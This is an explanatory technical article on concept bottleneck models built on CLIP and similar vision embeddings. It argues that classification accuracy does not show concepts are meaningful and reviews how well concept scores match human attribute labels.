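# Are concept explanations of vision models more interpretable than the models' own embeddings?

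## CLIP embeddings, concept bottlenecks and what is being compared

Many vision models first turn an image into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. A much simpler second model then predicts a label, such as "woodpecker", from those numbers. A person reading the embedding sees only several hundred decimals. Concept-based methods rewrite the list as scores for named concepts, such as "striped" or "yellow belly", so that a person can follow what went into a prediction. Their developers generally present these scores as more interpretable than the embedding. Far fewer researchers have tried to explain the embedding itself and then compared that explanation with the concept scores.

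### One space for images and texts

Much of this work builds on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and trained two networks together, one for images and one for texts. Both networks output vectors of the same length (512 numbers in some versions), so a photograph and a sentence end up as points in the same space. Closeness in that space means cosine similarity:

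$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The dot product $u\cdot v$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing it by the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product. For each batch of $N$ image-text pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones.

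CLIP's image and text embeddings are enough to build a classifier. To sort bird photographs by species, one writes "A photo of a {label}." for every species, embeds the sentences, and picks the sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. The method is called zero-shot because it needs no labelled bird photographs. Radford and colleagues point out that it is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. A linear probe has the same form but learns its weights from labelled images. On most of the datasets they tested, the zero-shot classifier was 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate than the probe, so the image embedding contains a good deal of information that the class names alone do not extract. Researchers therefore usually compare concept methods with a linear probe.

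### One bird, two classifiers

Take a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker from CUB, a standard dataset of 11,788 bird photographs in 200 species. Let $z$ be its embedding, with $d$ dimensions. The linear probe has one weight for each combination of species $y$ and embedding dimension $k$, and computes a class score for every species:

$$s_y=\sum_{k=1}^{d}V_{y,k}\,z_k+b_y$$

The model predicts the species with the highest score. We can inspect every product $V_{y,k}z_k$, and the products plus the constant $b_y$ add up to exactly the class score. But a birdwatcher can't interpret a line such as "dimension 212 added 0.7 to woodpecker".

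A concept bottleneck model (CBM) inserts a step. It first computes a concept score $c_j$ for each named concept $j$, and then computes the class scores from the concept scores alone. In the simplest version for CLIP, the concept score is the dot product of the image embedding with $t_j$, the text embedding of a phrase such as "a red head":

$$c_j=t_j\cdot z,\qquad s_y=\sum_j W_{y,j}\,c_j+b_y$$

The contribution of a concept is its weight times its score. As an invented example, suppose the scores are rescaled so that 0 is average, and the photograph scores 3 on "a red head" and −1 on "a rosy breast". If the woodpecker weights are 0.8 and −0.3, the first concept contributes 2.4 and the second 0.3, so the missing rosy breast counts slightly in the woodpecker's favour. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes an explanation of this kind, in which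 "a red head" contributes most and the absence of "a rosy breast" adds further support.

Putting the first formula into the second gives

$$s_y=\Big(\sum_j W_{y,j}\,t_j\Big)\cdot z+b_y$$

So this CBM is a linear classifier on the embedding. The bottleneck only restricts its weights to linear combinations of the concept vectors, and this restriction loosens as concepts are added. Once $d$ of the concept vectors are linearly independent, a CBM with unrestricted weights can match any linear probe, even if the concepts are random words.

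In practice, researchers also keep the class layer sparse, meaning that most weights are zero. Oikarinen and colleagues allow 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Without that limit, the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the decision in the example they show, and they judged the model "practically uninterpretable", although every concept still had its name. Such a CBM differs from an ordinary linear probe in both names and sparsity, but a linear probe can be sparse too. A comparison that changes both at once cannot show which one helped.

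### Where the concepts come from

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 CBM papers, including 50 from 2025 and two from 2020. It distinguishes the choice of concepts and their meanings from how a model detects them in the data. Most of the current variety in CBMs comes from a few designs from 2020 to 2024, which differ in both respects.

In the original design, people supply both. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network $g$ to predict human-labelled concepts from the image $x$ and a second model $f$ to predict the class from those concepts, so that the output is $f(g(x))$. The attraction was that people could intervene on the concepts. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur on a knee x-ray is an artefact can correct that concept's score and watch the predicted severity change.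 For birds, they used 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the labels were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". The labels therefore describe the typical member of a species, and a photograph keeps its label even when the wing is out of view.

Labelling is expensive, and Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided most of it by building on a trained, frozen model. Their method needs a concept bank, which holds one vector per concept. For "stripes" they took 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, fitted a linear boundary between the two sets of embeddings, and used the direction perpendicular to it as $t_j$. The images need not come from the classifier's own dataset. With CLIP, the text embedding of "stripes"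 can serve as the vector, so no example images are needed. Where the concepts left out too much information, they added a residual term, a second linear classifier that predicts the class directly from the embedding. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but part of the class score then bypasses the concepts.

Later methods used language models to choose the concepts. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which collects 500 sentences per class from GPT-3 (for sparrows, "brown head with white stripes"), cuts them into short phrases and keeps a varied subset that separates the classes well. The concept score is CLIP's dot product, as in the woodpecker example. Oikarinen and colleagues also got their lists from GPT-3, but their Label-Free CBM works with image models other than CLIP. It learns a linear map from the other model's embedding to concept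 scores, fitted so that each score rises and falls with CLIP's similarity between image and phrase, and it drops any concept for which the match is poor. Neither method has a person check whether a bird has a red head, so the concept scores are only as accurate as CLIP's.

CLIP gives every image some similarity to every word in the dictionary, which makes for a long explanation. SpLiCE looks for a short list of words that together rebuild the embedding. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions, put their text embeddings into the columns of a matrix $C$, and solved for each image

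$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\|Cw-z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total weight, which drives most weights to zero and typically leaves 5 to 20 words. Weights cannot be negative, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy somewhat different regions of the space, so the method first subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each word embedding.

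All of this assumes that concepts combine additively in CLIP's embedding space. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and compared the embedding of the combined image with a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. The best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the cosine similarity between the sum and the real embedding was 0.76. This is decent support for rough additivity, though the sum leaves a fair amount of the real embedding unexplained.

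A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the order and finds the directions before the words. It is a small network that rewrites the embedding as a longer list $h$, mostly zeros, and rebuilds the embedding from it:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ez),\qquad \hat z=Dh,\qquad \text{loss}=\|\hat z-z\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ on a large set of unlabelled images. Each entry of $h$ has its own column in $D$, which is the direction that entry adds to the reconstruction. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues compared each column with the text embeddings of 20,000 English words and named the entry after the closest one. They then trained a linear classifier on the named entries. They note that sparsity does not guarantee a meaning for every entry. The names also depend on the word list. Two entries, one for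 arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, were both named "bridge". When the researchers removed that word, the arch-bridge entry became "prague" and the suspension-bridge entry became "lisbon", after cities with prominent bridges of those kinds.

Recent methods mostly refine or recombine these steps. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts directions from the embedding, has a multimodal language model name them, and then represents each image as a sparse combination of them, much as SpLiCE does. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) is about finding better names for the entries of SAEs. One of these SAEs has 30,000 entries, of which 64 are active per image.

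### Ways to explain the embedding itself

Below, "unit" means any coordinate that someone offers for inspection, whether a concept score, an SAE entry or an embedding dimension. Researchers can inspect embedding dimensions in the same ways as other units. The simplest way is to run a large set of images through the model and show the ten or so with the highest value on the dimension. Other methods add a description in words. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) records a neuron's activation on every image, computes CLIP's similarity between the same images and each word on a list, and picks the word whose pattern of similarities best fits the activations. MILAN, also from 2022, captions the top images using a model trained on human descriptions of such image sets.

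Individual neurons can be hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a neuron from a CLIP-type model that responds to cellphones, rulers and other unrelated objects. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores concepts as combinations of neurons rather than one per neuron. For CLIP's final embedding, the training objective gives another reason to expect this. It depends on the embeddings only through their cosine similarities, and rotating all image and text embeddings together changes their coordinates but not these similarities. The objective therefore does not tie "red" or "beak" to any single dimension. The training algorithm might still favour some axes, so this does not prove that the dimensions are meaningless.

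Showing nearest neighbours avoids the problem. The viewer sees the images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that of the image in question. For the woodpecker, these might be other woodpeckers or other birds on tree trunks, and either result tells the viewer something about which images the embedding places close together. Rotating the embedding space does not change the neighbours, so an embedding could be nearly unreadable dimension by dimension and still be quite informative through its neighbours. A study that shows people only single dimensions has therefore tested one way of displaying the embedding, probably an unfavourable one.

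### Five claims in one phrase

"More interpretable" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own test.

1. The names are right: the score for "curved beak" follows the curve of the beak. One tests this against human labels, or by changing the beak in the image.
2. The explanation describes the model faithfully. Here the test is whether it reproduces what the original model computes and predicts.
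3. People recognise the units, in the sense that they can see what a unit's top images have in common.
4. People can predict the model. Given the explanation, they guess its output on new images better than they would without it. This property goes by the name of simulatability.
5. People decide better, for instance by accepting the model's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the next. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes how a model can predict "curved beak" from cues to the species as a whole. The class layer then learns to use the score as evidence about species, so a person who corrects the score after looking at the beak gives the layer a number that means something different from what it learned. Such a model can be accurate, and people may find its explanations plausible, even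 though the concept's name is wrong. A related fault is leakage, in which the scores carry information about the class that the named concepts do not contain. People can also recognize what an entry's images have in common when its name is wrong. The SAE entry whose name became "prague" still had bridges among its top images, and a viewer could easily have seen what they shared.

Faithfulness raises another problem for CBMs. A CBM is a new classifier, and its list of contributions describes its own last layer exactly. The list does not explain how the concept scores were computed, and it need not match the linear probe that the CBM replaces. The probe's own list of 512 products is a perfectly faithful account of how the probe gets from embedding to class, but hardly anyone could use it to predict how the probe will classify the next bird.

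## Why classification accuracy cannot show that concepts are meaningful

Developers of concept methods report classification accuracy more often than anything else, and many report little else. If a classifier receives only the concept scores and still identifies the species correctly, the scores must contain enough information to distinguish the species. However, this does not show that the model recognises birds by their heads and beaks, even if the scores have names like "red head" and "curved beak", because the names play no part in the computation. Shuffling the names in a trained CBM would change every explanation without changing any prediction.

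One could argue that high accuracy is at least indirect evidence of good concepts, because a text encoder produced the concept vectors from the concepts' names. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the classifier would be if those names were replaced with meaningless phrases.

### The same classifier in other words

The proof that a CBM with enough concepts can match any linear probe is short. Let $T$ be the matrix whose $k$ rows are the concept vectors, so that the concept scores are $s=Tz$. Suppose that $T$ has full column rank, which means that $d$ of its rows are linearly independent. (This takes at least as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions.) Then the matrix

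$$T^{+}=(T^\top T)^{-1}T^\top$$

exists and satisfies $T^{+}T=I$, so it turns the concept scores back into the embedding. Now take any linear classifier on the embedding, with weights $v$ and constant $b$ for some class, and give the concepts the weights $w=(T^{+})^\top v$. For every image,

$$w\cdot s+b=v^\top T^{+}Tz+b=v\cdot z+b.$$

The concept model therefore computes exactly the class scores of the original classifier. Since every CBM of this kind is also a linear classifier on the embedding, CBMs and linear classifiers can represent the same set of classifiers, whatever the words behind $T$ mean. For a 512-dimensional CLIP model, 512 phrases about Roman law would be enough, provided their embeddings are linearly independent. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law as a baseline, along with random strings.

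Despite the equivalence, training can find different classifiers for a CBM and a linear probe, so the CBM can be more accurate. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PS-CBM, which was more accurate than the probe on all 11 datasets tested, for example 70.1% against 67.4% on CUB. If its concept layer is linear, as is usual, some set of probe weights would be exactly as accurate. The gain then comes from training, and a better-trained probe could match it.

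### One model, two explanations

With more concepts than dimensions, the concept weights are not even unique. Take an embedding with two dimensions and three concepts, with vectors $t_1=(1,0)$ for "red head", $t_2=(0.6,0.8)$ for "long beak" and $t_3=(0,1)$ for "webbed feet". A photograph with embedding $z=(0.8,0.6)$ gets the scores 0.8, 0.96 and 0.6. Here are two sets of weights for the same class:

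| Concept | Score | Weight A | Contribution A | Weight B | Contribution B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 0.80 | 2 | 1.60 | 2.6 | 2.08 |
| long beak | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.96 |
| webbed feet | 0.60 | −1 | −0.60 | −0.2 | −0.12 |
| Class score | | | 1.00 | | 1.00 |

The two models give the same class score for every image, not just this photograph. Both $2t_1-t_3$ and $2.6t_1-t_2-0.2t_3$ equal $(2,-1)$, so the models are the same classifier on the embedding. Yet the long beak is irrelevant under A and counts heavily against the class under B, and neither explanation contains an error. The ambiguity arises because $t_2=0.6t_1+0.8t_3$, so we can add any multiple of $(0.6,-1,0.8)$ to the weights without changing any class score.

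In general, with $k$ concepts in $d$ dimensions, there are at least $k-d$ independent directions in which the concept weights can change without changing the class score. LaBo uses 10,000 concepts on CUB by default, which leaves at least 9,488 such directions on a 512-dimensional embedding. The linear probe does not have this problem, because only one set of weights produces a given class score as long as the embeddings vary in every direction.

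A sparsity penalty on the total size of the weights picks out one solution. In the example, it selects A, whose weights add up to 3 in absolute value, over B, whose weights add up to 3.8. But the weights $(2.75,-1.25,0)$ give the same classifier and also use only two concepts, the head and the beak. If the "webbed feet" scores were rescaled to a third of their size, the penalty would select these weights instead. The concepts that appear in the explanation therefore depend on how the scores are scaled.

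### Fewer concepts than dimensions

Many bottlenecks have fewer concepts than the embedding has dimensions, so the inverse above does not exist. Random concepts can still work well. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a bound on how much they lose. They draw $k$ concept vectors from a normal distribution and ask how closely the best linear classifier on the $k$ scores can imitate a given classifier with weights $v$. The expected squared error $E(k)$ satisfies

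$$E(k)\le\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\|v\|^2\ \text{ for } k<d,\qquad E(k)=0\ \text{ for } k\ge d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. The $k$ random vectors span a random subspace, which captures on average a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $v$. The rest is lost. The bound is pessimistic, since it treats the embeddings as if they varied equally in all directions.

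The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result in geometry, explains why fewer random directions are often enough. Given $n$ points and a suitably scaled random matrix $P$ with $K$ rows, it guarantees with high probability that

$$(1-\varepsilon)\|x-x'\|^2\le\|Px-Px'\|^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\|x-x'\|^2$$

for every pair of points, once $K$ is of the order of $\log n/\varepsilon^2$. The original dimension $d$ does not appear. Random projections approximately preserve dot products as well, and this yields a classifier without any training. Give each random concept a weight equal to the dot product of its own vector with $v$. The class score is then $(Pv)\cdot(Pz)\approx v\cdot z$, with a typical error of about $\|v\|\|z\|/\sqrt{K}$. A class that was well ahead of its rivals will usually stay ahead.

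One recent method builds its weights in just this way, with words in place of random vectors. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a small network that maps an image classifier's embedding into the space of a text encoder, where the vector $u_y$ of each class name serves as that class's weights. Each concept's weight for a class is the similarity of the two texts, so the class score becomes

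$$s_y=z\cdot(T^\top T)\,u_y.$$

If $T^\top T$ were the identity matrix, we would recover the feature-based classifier exactly. A large set of random directions brings $T^\top T$ close to a multiple of the identity, and multiplying all class scores by the same positive number does not change the prediction. With a concept model built on common English words, a ResNet-50 reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, compared with 76.1% originally. From results like this, Sammani and colleagues conclude that any classifier can become inherently interpretable with little loss of accuracy. But we would expect thousands of arbitrary directions to preserve accuracy about as well.

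The basic lemma covers a finite set of images. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) extends the argument to all the images a network might see. It assumes that embeddings lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension $m$, as a sheet of paper remains two-dimensional however one bends it. Then the number of random concepts needed to preserve all distances grows in proportion to $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$. Strongly curved surfaces need more concepts.

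If the surface is flat, they can recover the embedding exactly. Write $z=Uq$, where the $m$ columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $q$ holds the image's $m$ coordinates. The random scores are $s=Pz=PUq$. When there are at least $m$ of them, $PU$ has full column rank with probability 1, and therefore

$$q=(PU)^{+}s,\qquad z=U(PU)^{+}s.$$

The last layer can rebuild the embedding from the concept scores and apply the original classifier to it in one linear step. If the embeddings of a 512-dimensional model lay in a 60-dimensional subspace, 60 meaningless concepts would be enough to reproduce the original predictions exactly.

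Real embeddings lie on a surface that is at best roughly flat. If the surface is curved, recovering the embeddings may take a nonlinear last layer, but CBMs usually have a linear one. So the theory explains how random concepts could do well, but measuring how well they actually do takes experiments.

### Random words in practice

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared bird attributes from GPT-3 with strings of one to five random English words on the bird dataset CUB. With 512 concepts, the random words gave the same accuracy as the attributes. Their accuracy fell only a little with 256 concepts, but sharply with 64. The researchers suggest that CLIP's embeddings of random words are nearly perpendicular to one another, so 512 of them preserve almost all the information in a 512-dimensional embedding.

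They also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These phrases at least describe birds, but they did better than random words only when there were few concepts. With many concepts they did worse, because their embeddings are too similar. So when the bottleneck is large, accuracy depends more on how varied the directions are than on how relevant they are.

Two further results from Yan and colleagues also suggest that high accuracy doesn't show that concepts are meaningful. In the first, a linear classifier reached 47.4% accuracy using CUB's 312 human-labelled attributes, 52.6% using CLIP scores for human-designed attributes, and 65.2% using 312 selected GPT-3 attributes. Noise in the human labels explains part of this, but a yes-or-no label also carries less incidental information about the image than a CLIP score does. In the second, they used the class labels to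 help choose 32 attributes. Accuracy was almost the same whether GPT-3 had written the candidates for the bird species in CUB (60.3%) or for the classes of ImageNet (60.4%), though ImageNet does include some birds.

*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) found that, in zero-shot classification, adding random words and characters to CLIP's prompts worked as well as adding GPT's descriptions of the classes. The linear equivalence does not explain this result, since the prompts still contained the class names and there was no last layer to train. But it is another case in which descriptions raised accuracy for reasons unrelated to their content.

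Schmalwasser and colleagues ran a broader comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They froze a CLIP image encoder, drew random concept vectors and trained only the linear last layer. As they added vectors, accuracy approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder rebuilt the embedding from the scores on these vectors with less error. They also tested CBMs with real concepts. Some learned their concepts from Broden, a collection of images with concept labels. Others used vision-language models to label concepts from sources such as ConceptNet (a database of general knowledge) and GPT. With as many concepts as there were random vectors, these CBMs were only marginally more accurate. The pattern was the same on CUB, the ten-class CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes.

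Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, give exact figures for random dictionary phrases. In a CBM for CIFAR-10, 64 such phrases were enough for 90% accuracy, though the CLIP embedding has 512 dimensions. They also compared random phrases with LaBo's concepts on five datasets, using equal numbers of concepts and no sparsity penalty:

| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo | Linear probe |
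|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

On the first three datasets, real concepts add less than three percentage points of accuracy over random ones. On CUB they add 13, which is hard to reconcile with Yan and colleagues' finding that using only 256 random concepts with the same CLIP model caused little loss on CUB. The difference may be due to the training procedures, since training can fail to reach good weights even when they exist. How much the words contribute to accuracy varies widely between datasets, and we can't determine it from a CBM's accuracy without a random baseline for comparison.

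### Where the equivalence breaks down

With very few concepts, random directions miss too much of the embedding. Wang and Paschke use this in their model, which replaces the single bottleneck with a decision tree. An image of a cat first goes to "animal" rather than "vehicle", then to a narrower group, and each branching point has its own small set of concepts. Random concepts keep the classes separable only if every branching point has about as many of them as a whole ordinary CBM. With 60 concepts on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 91.6% accuracy with real concepts and 76.5% with random ones.

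Some of the larger gap may come from how the concepts were selected rather than from the tree relying on their meaning, because the method uses the class labels to pick them. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke instead picked at random from candidate concepts, and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 81.3%, not far above the figure for random phrases. A fair baseline would apply the same selection to a large pool of random phrases. The tree's explanations can also be wrong. For one belted kingfisher, the active concepts included "orange streaks", which the bird did not have.

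Sparse weights impose a different limit. The weights $w=(T^{+})^\top v$ are generally nonzero for every concept, so a model that may use only five concepts per class cannot copy the probe this way. Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed comparing CBMs at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. With $C$ classes,

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{y,j}\ne 0\}.$$

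The limit has to apply during training, because showing only the five largest weights of a denser model leaves out others that affect its predictions. On CUB, deleting all the other weights changed 49% of the Label-Free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's.

Restricting the scores only partly prevents random concepts from reaching high accuracy. If scores cannot be negative, two opposite random directions still give $\max(0,t\cdot z)$ and $\max(0,-t\cdot z)$, and subtracting one from the other recovers $t\cdot z$. The non-negative weights $w$ in SpLiCE are not a linear function of the embedding, but they come from a reconstruction $Cw\approx z$. A classifier that applies the coefficients $C^\top v$ to these weights therefore computes $v\cdot Cw\approx v\cdot z$, and its accuracy depends on how good the reconstruction is. Binary scores lose information, since many embeddings produce the same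 pattern of zeros and ones, but a large number of binary scores for random directions can still locate an embedding quite precisely. They are a serious obstacle to random concepts only when there are few concepts.

### Does accuracy at matched sparsity settle it?

Defenders of accuracy as a measure can now reply that the random results come from bottlenecks that are too large or too dense. If a CBM classifies well with five concepts per class and random concepts do not, its concepts must be meaningful. Srivastava and colleagues provide the data for this reply. These are accuracies at an NEC of 5, where the random bottleneck could choose among 512 to 4,096 random directions:

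| Image model and dataset | Random directions | Label-Free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, CUB | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | not applicable | 73.2% |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | not applicable | 75.8% |

The reply is partly right. In most rows, random directions score well below trained concepts, so accuracy at low NEC does separate trained concepts from untrained ones. But in the last row, random directions beat the Label-Free CBM by 15 points. The image model evidently matters a lot. On ImageNet, random directions did more than twice as well with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as with CLIP, perhaps because a network trained on particular classes already groups its embeddings by class, so a few arbitrary directions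 can tell the groups apart. On CUB, random directions scored 69% without using any concepts, which may sound like a respectable score for a sparse CBM.

More fundamentally, random directions are the wrong control for a model with a trained concept layer. VLG-CBM, the most accurate model in the table, learns its concept scores from an object detector's labels. In each training photograph, the detector looks only for the concepts listed for the species shown. If "a red crest" is listed only for cardinals, the detector never looks for one on any other bird, so every positive example of the concept is a cardinal. The network can therefore learn the score by recognising cardinals from any cue in the photograph.

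*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tests this directly by replacing every concept name in VLG-CBM with a meaningless one, such as "bird pizza", while keeping the assignment of concepts to classes. The word "bird" was included so that the detector would report at least some matches. In the paper's examples, the retrained model still classified images correctly using only one or two of these concepts. A low NEC does not prevent this, because one concept is enough to identify a class if it stands for that class, whatever its name.

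PS-CBM's labels have the same weakness. A concept counts as present only if CLIP's similarity is high enough and the image belongs to a class to which the method has assigned the concept. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless take its high accuracy with relatively few concepts, 78.3% with 545 on average, as a sign that the concepts are well grounded in the images. They also propose a measure that combines accuracy with economy:

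$$\mathrm{CEA}=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{(\log_{k_0} m)^{\beta}},\qquad k_0=\lceil\log_2 C\rceil.$$

Here $m$ is the number of concepts, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for using many concepts. The quantity $k_0$ is the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that can tell all the classes apart, which is eight for the 200 species in CUB. We could give each species its own arbitrary eight-digit binary code and train a network to predict the digits. A network that predicted every digit correctly would reach the maximum score of 1, even if none of its eight "concepts" corresponded to anything visible on a bird.

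## Whether concept scores track the concepts they are named after

Concept faithfulness is the degree to which a score tracks the concept it is named after. Testing a score named "red crest" requires checking photographs to see whether the score is higher for birds with red crests than for other birds.

Schmalwasser and colleagues define it formally. Let $z(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, $c$ the true concept values, and $\pi$ the function that turns embeddings into concept scores. Then $\pi$ is faithful if no other function of the same type has a lower expected error:

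$$\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi'(z(x)),c)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures error, and the images come from the task the model is meant to solve. A "striped" score that works on fabrics but fails on birds is therefore unfaithful in a bird classifier. However, faithfulness is relative to the information in the embedding. If an embedding held no information about beaks, the best possible beak score would be a constant, and that constant would count as faithful. For this reason, researchers also report how closely the scores match human labels.

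### Why 90% can be a bad result

Suppose two of ten photographs show a red crest, and a model's "red crest" score ranks these two first and fourth. If the model marks the concept as present in its top four photographs, it is right about eight of the ten, so its binary accuracy is 80%. A model that never marks the concept as present would have the same accuracy.

Precision, the share of marked photographs that show the concept, is more informative. Here it is two out of four, or 0.5. Average precision needs no cut-off. It is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each photograph that shows the concept, here $(1/1+2/4)/2=0.75$. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random photograph with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. The model ranks 14 of the 16 such pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.875. Random scores have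 an AUC of 0.5 on average, and their precision is roughly the share of all photographs that show the concept.

On CUB, a typical photograph has about 30 of the 312 attributes. A model that marked every attribute as absent would therefore have a binary accuracy of about 90%.

### CLIP's scores for birds and scenes

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) compared concept scores with human labels for individual photographs on CUB and on SUN, a scene dataset with 102 attributes. They tested CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name, and scores from a linear layer that they trained on the human labels. On CUB, CLIP's similarities had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance, and a mean average precision of 16%, where random scores would get about 10%. The trained layer reached 0.88 and 61%. CLIP did better on SUN than on CUB, with an AUC of 0.75, but the trained layer reached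 0.95. Using a larger CLIP model changed little.

Both kinds of score come from the same image embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain a good deal of information about the attributes, but CLIP's text vectors mostly fail to extract it.

Panousis and Marcos then built classifiers on both kinds of score. For each image, a gate switches most concepts off, and the class layer sees only those that remain. They compared several ways of keeping the number of active concepts low. One of them, $\ell_0$, penalises that number directly, while the Bernoulli version treats each switch as a random variable that is rarely on. These are results for the smaller CLIP model, where sparsity is the share of concepts that are off:

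| Dataset and scores | Gate | Class accuracy | Sparsity | Concept precision | Binary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CLIP | $\ell_0$ | 76.6% | 0.838 | 0.148 | 78.3% |
| CUB, CLIP | Bernoulli | 69.7% | 0.955 | 0.196 | 87.2% |
| CUB, trained layer | $\ell_0$ | 73.5% | 0.821 | 0.331 | 83.9% |
| CUB, trained layer | Bernoulli | 69.6% | 0.962 | 0.527 | 90.1% |
| SUN, CLIP | $\ell_0$ | 60.5% | 0.566 | 0.101 | 58.8% |
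| SUN, trained layer | Bernoulli | 52.2% | 0.863 | 0.327 | 88.7% |

The most accurate classifier on CUB uses about 50 attributes per photograph, of which seven or eight are correct. Picking 50 at random would give about five correct ones. The two Bernoulli models on CUB classify equally well, but their concept precisions are 0.196 and 0.527. Their binary accuracies differ by only three points, and neither beats that of a model that marks no attributes.

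For a photograph of a cactus wren with 34 labelled attributes, the Bernoulli model with the trained layer picked 12 attributes and got 6 right. The $\ell_0$ model with CLIP's scores picked 27 and got 2 right.

However, precision can be low even when the scores are right. The gate learns only from the class labels, so it may keep a concept because its absence is informative, as with the missing rosy breast in the woodpecker example, and precision counts this as an error. The same problem affects the figures for other CBMs, where Panousis and Marcos counted a concept as active if it contributed strongly for or against the predicted class. The Label-Free CBM had a precision of 0.169 and the post-hoc CBM 0.109, no better than picking attributes at random. Both had to use CUB's attribute list, although their developers designed them for larger vocabularies. The AUC of 0.54 is stronger evidence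 against CLIP's scores, because it depends only on whether they are higher when the attribute is present.

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same gap between class accuracy and concept accuracy. A model with CLIP-based concepts reached 75.8% class accuracy on CUB, but its concepts were only 24.4% accurate on the paper's measure. CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts, so a mostly red bird would also get a high score for red wings. Training on a small number of concept labels raised concept accuracy to 63.5% and class accuracy to 81.5%.

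### The species or the part?

A concept score can also be correct only because CLIP recognizes the kind of object that usually has the part, not the part itself. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They chose a concept strongly linked to one class and not linked to another, and compared CLIP's scores on three sets of images: the first class with the part, the first class without it, and the second class.

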